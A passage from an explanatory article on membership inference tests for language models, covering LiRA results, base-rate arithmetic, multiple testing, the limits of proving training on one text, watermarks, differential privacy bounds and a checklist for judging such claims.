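Shi, Xiang and colleagues also removed the matching for seven kinds of data. No attack kept a stable AUC, and the largest change was 42 points. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain likelihood by 29 points and lowered that of the zlib comparison by 31. A mismatched split can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one. ReCaLL, which reached an AUC of 85% to 96% on most of the Wikipedia sets in the previous section, scored 46% on the matched texts. On GSM8K it scored 10%, so it ranked non-members above members nine times out of ten. ReCaLL adds a prefix of unseen text, which should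 make members harder to predict. But GSM8K problems all have a similar format, so the prefix works as an example and makes them easier to predict.

These weak results are for pre-training data, which is huge. Tests can work very well on data from fine-tuning, where a developer continues training on a small collection. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, combined several probability scores and compared them with the public base model's scores. On one open model, they identified 85% to 94% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

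### How far the strongest attack gets

The cheap attacks might fail because they are crude, or because pre-training leaves too little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with LiRA, a far more expensive attack. It works as follows:

1. Take a pool of texts and train 128 reference models, each on a different random half. About 64 of them will have seen any given text.
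2. Compute the text's average error under all 128 models. This gives one spread of values for models that saw the text and another for models that did not.
3. Compute the error under the target model and work out how much better it fits the first spread than the second.

Suppose the error averages 2.0 in models that saw the text and 2.1 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the errors are normally distributed, an error of 1.95 in the target model is 2.7 times as likely if it saw the text as if it did not.

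Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. When the models went through a recommended amount of data once, as is common in practice, the AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9% and did not rise steadily with model size. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely raised the AUC, but repeated training raised it much more. A model with 44 million parameters gave 62.0% after one pass through its data and 74.4% after two passes through half as much data.

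LiRA more often detected texts that were long, had unusual words, or came late in training. For many other members, its verdict was close to chance and could change with the random order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. Detecting a member also doesn't mean that the model can recite it. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

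An outside tester can't use this attack on a commercial model, since it requires training many similar models on similar data. Its results are a useful guide to how well tests that need less computation can work on ordinary web text, but they aren't a strict upper limit. The target models were small, and the simple attacks came close to 100% on GSM8K with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

### What a positive result is worth

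Suppose the success rate is sound. The chance that a flagged text is really a member still depends on how many of the tested texts are members. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, that chance is

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Averaged over GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, Niu and colleagues found 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Imagine 10,000 candidates of which 100 are members. The test flags 42 members and 495 non-members, so only 8% of its positive results are right.

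| Share of members among the candidates | Chance that a flagged text is a member | Chance that an unflagged text is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 48% | 6% |
| 50% | 89% | 38% |

The last column shows that a negative result is only weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. If half of the candidates are members, more than a third of the texts classified as unseen were in the training data.

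A quicker way to do this calculation is to divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. Here the result is 8.4, so a positive verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 8.4, whatever they were before. Of the 1,000 texts LiRA ranked highest, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half the texts in the pool were members, so being in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds by about 2.5. In a pool with 1% members and the same multiplier, only about 2.4% of the top-ranked texts would be members.

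The starting share isn't always known, but a reviewer can often narrow it down. A Wikipedia article from 2015 was very probably in the training data of any large model, so a positive test adds almost nothing. A private letter that never appeared online has a starting chance close to zero, and it stays low after a positive test that multiplies the odds by 8.4. To raise a 1% starting chance to 95%, a test that finds 42% of members needs a false positive rate of about 0.02%. Showing that a test is this reliable takes more than 13,000 known non-members with no false positives, and Niu and colleagues had 113 per model.

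### Many tests at once

The same arithmetic applies to scans of a vocabulary. If a test wrongly declares 1% of untrained tokens to be trained, a scan of 200,000 untrained tokens yields 2,000 false findings. A search for under-trained tokens can instead wrongly flag normal tokens, and nearly all tokens are normal. Waligóra's first pass over GPT-4 raised 1,143 false alarms among roughly 100,000 tokens, which is close to 1% but more than twice the 478 confirmed anomalies.

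Land and Bartolo's repetition test has a much lower false-alarm rate. It flagged about 0.4% of OLMo's vocabulary in total, so the rate can't be higher than that.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding in 200,000 tests at 1%, each test needs a p-value below 0.00000005. A ranking test would need 20 million controls per candidate to reach that. Confirming the hits with a different kind of test is usually easier. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, 2,000 false findings shrink to 20. Repeating the same prompt doesn't achieve this, because a prompt that fails once will usually fail again for the same reason.

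Unreported tests are harder to spot. A tester who tries 15 independent scores, each with a 5% false positive rate, on a text that wasn't in the training data has a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Real scores are strongly correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but a reviewer can't correct for tests that the tester didn't report.

### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate for one text

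Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a membership test, however good, cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text.

Their argument starts from what the false positive rate means in a dispute. A developer who denies using an article is describing a world in which the company collected the same data without that article and trained the model on the rest. The relevant rate is the chance that the test would still accuse the model in that world:

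$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the article, $D_0$ is the training data without it, $f$ is a model trained on that data, $T$ is the test's score, and $S$ is the set of scores that count as positive. Measuring this rate would require retraining the model many times without the article. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and each run would cost far too much.

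Testers instead keep the one existing model and count how often the test gives a false alarm on other texts, which can be very misleading. Suppose half of the models trained without the article would predict it perfectly by an accident of training, and all of them would predict every other unseen text badly. A tester who tries a thousand other unseen texts gets no false alarms and reports a rate near 0%, but the real rate for this article is 50%.

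Articles published just before and just after the model's cutoff date (the date at which its training data ends) may make better comparison texts. Because language changes gradually, Meeus and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from economics that looks for a jump in the scores exactly at that date. Zhang, Das and colleagues see three difficulties. The approach only works for articles from those few weeks. Developers' cutoff dates are also unreliable, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later text. Finally, a company may have collected a website long before the cutoff. If it copied a newspaper's archive in 2022 and stopped collecting everything else in April 2023, the newspaper's articles from March 2023 are not in the data, and testing them would wrongly clear the company of using the archive.

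Random strings avoid the problem, whether a publisher inserts them or they were already on the page, like the hashes of Rossi and colleagues. A model may assign the highest probability to one of 1,000 possible strings by accident, but the chance that it is the one on the page is only 1 in 1,000.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept a second kind of random mark, a statistical watermark in the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the publisher writes the text with a language model adjusted to choose green tokens slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce more green tokens than expected. Earlier experiments could detect this reliably when 5% of the training text carried the mark. No single rights holder could reach that share of a pre-training corpus, though it is plausible for a small fine-tuning set. Authors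 would also have to let a language model write or reword their text.

The argument is convincing for claims of statistical proof, but other evidence still has value. No one can give a defensible error rate for an ordinary paragraph with a slightly raised likelihood, though an exact rate is hardly necessary when the model recites a long passage word for word.

### What a correct positive leaves open

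Even a correct verdict leaves out much of what people usually want to know, such as where the model got the text. It may have learned the text from the rights holder's website, a pirated copy, or a quotation in a review or court filing. Zhang, Das and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. A model trained only on the books' Wikipedia pages might be able to do the same.

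The verdict also doesn't show when the text entered the training data or how many copies there were. A company may have collected the text years before the cutoff, or added it in post-training. A strong signal may come from one text that the model was trained on many times or late in training, or from dozens of slightly different versions on different sites.

Near-copies make it unclear what counts as a member. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company in court and is discredited when the company shows how often the test fails on such near-copies. Duan and colleagues found the reverse with language models. When they replaced a single random token in texts that Pythia had trained on, an attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts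 at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. A publisher who tests the printed version of an article could therefore get a negative result even if the model trained on a lightly edited web version.

Finally, the text may not come from training. Many chat products search the web while they answer, and a passage from a page they just retrieved looks exactly like a memorized one. A tester should use the API with all tools switched off, then ask the model to quote a page published that week. If it can, a search tool is still active. The tester should also make sure the passage does not appear in the prompt or earlier in the conversation.

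### The differential privacy bound

Developers can limit what any such test reveals by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record changes the outcome much. As Rossi and colleagues state the definition, a training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

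$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

Let $S$ be all the models for which a given test declares the record a member. The left side is then the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a $\delta$ of one in a million and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than 2.7% of members, even with full access to the weights. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by at most about 2.7, so a 1% starting chance can't rise above 2.7%. The limit on members found rises to 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ the formula gives more than 100% and rules out almost nothing. If an auditor reliably finds 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate, a developer's claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ is false.

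The guarantee covers one record, which for a language model is typically one document or one fixed-length piece of text. If five records contain the same name, the $\varepsilon$ for all five together is five times as large, so a model trained at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives that name hardly any protection. A username that appears in 400 forum posts gets practically none. Duan and colleagues note that the standard definition doesn't directly cover paraphrases, so a secret that several documents express in different words can still leak. Training the model privately also doesn't protect the text used to build its vocabulary if the developer built the vocabulary without such protection.

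### A checklist for judging a claim

1. What is the claim about: one token, one passage or a whole collection? A positive result for a 32-word extract doesn't cover the rest of the book.
2. Can a classifier that never queries the model separate the claimed members from the non-members? Ask for its AUC, which should be close to 50%.
3. What share of members does the test find at a false positive rate of 1% or less, on the same kind of text and a similar model? If the test gave no false alarms on $N$ known non-members, the most it can show is a rate below about $3/N$.
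4. How likely was membership before the test? Multiply those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.
5. How many candidates, prompts and scores did the tester try, and did the tester fix the threshold in advance?
6. Did chance pick the string from a known set of alternatives? If not, ask which controls the tester used and whether the result holds against the closest ones available.
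7. Does the same procedure come out negative on texts written after the model's release?
8. Could the text have reached the model through quotations, copies, the prompt or a search tool?
9. Did the tester record the exact model version, the settings, the date and the raw responses, so that someone else can repeat the test?
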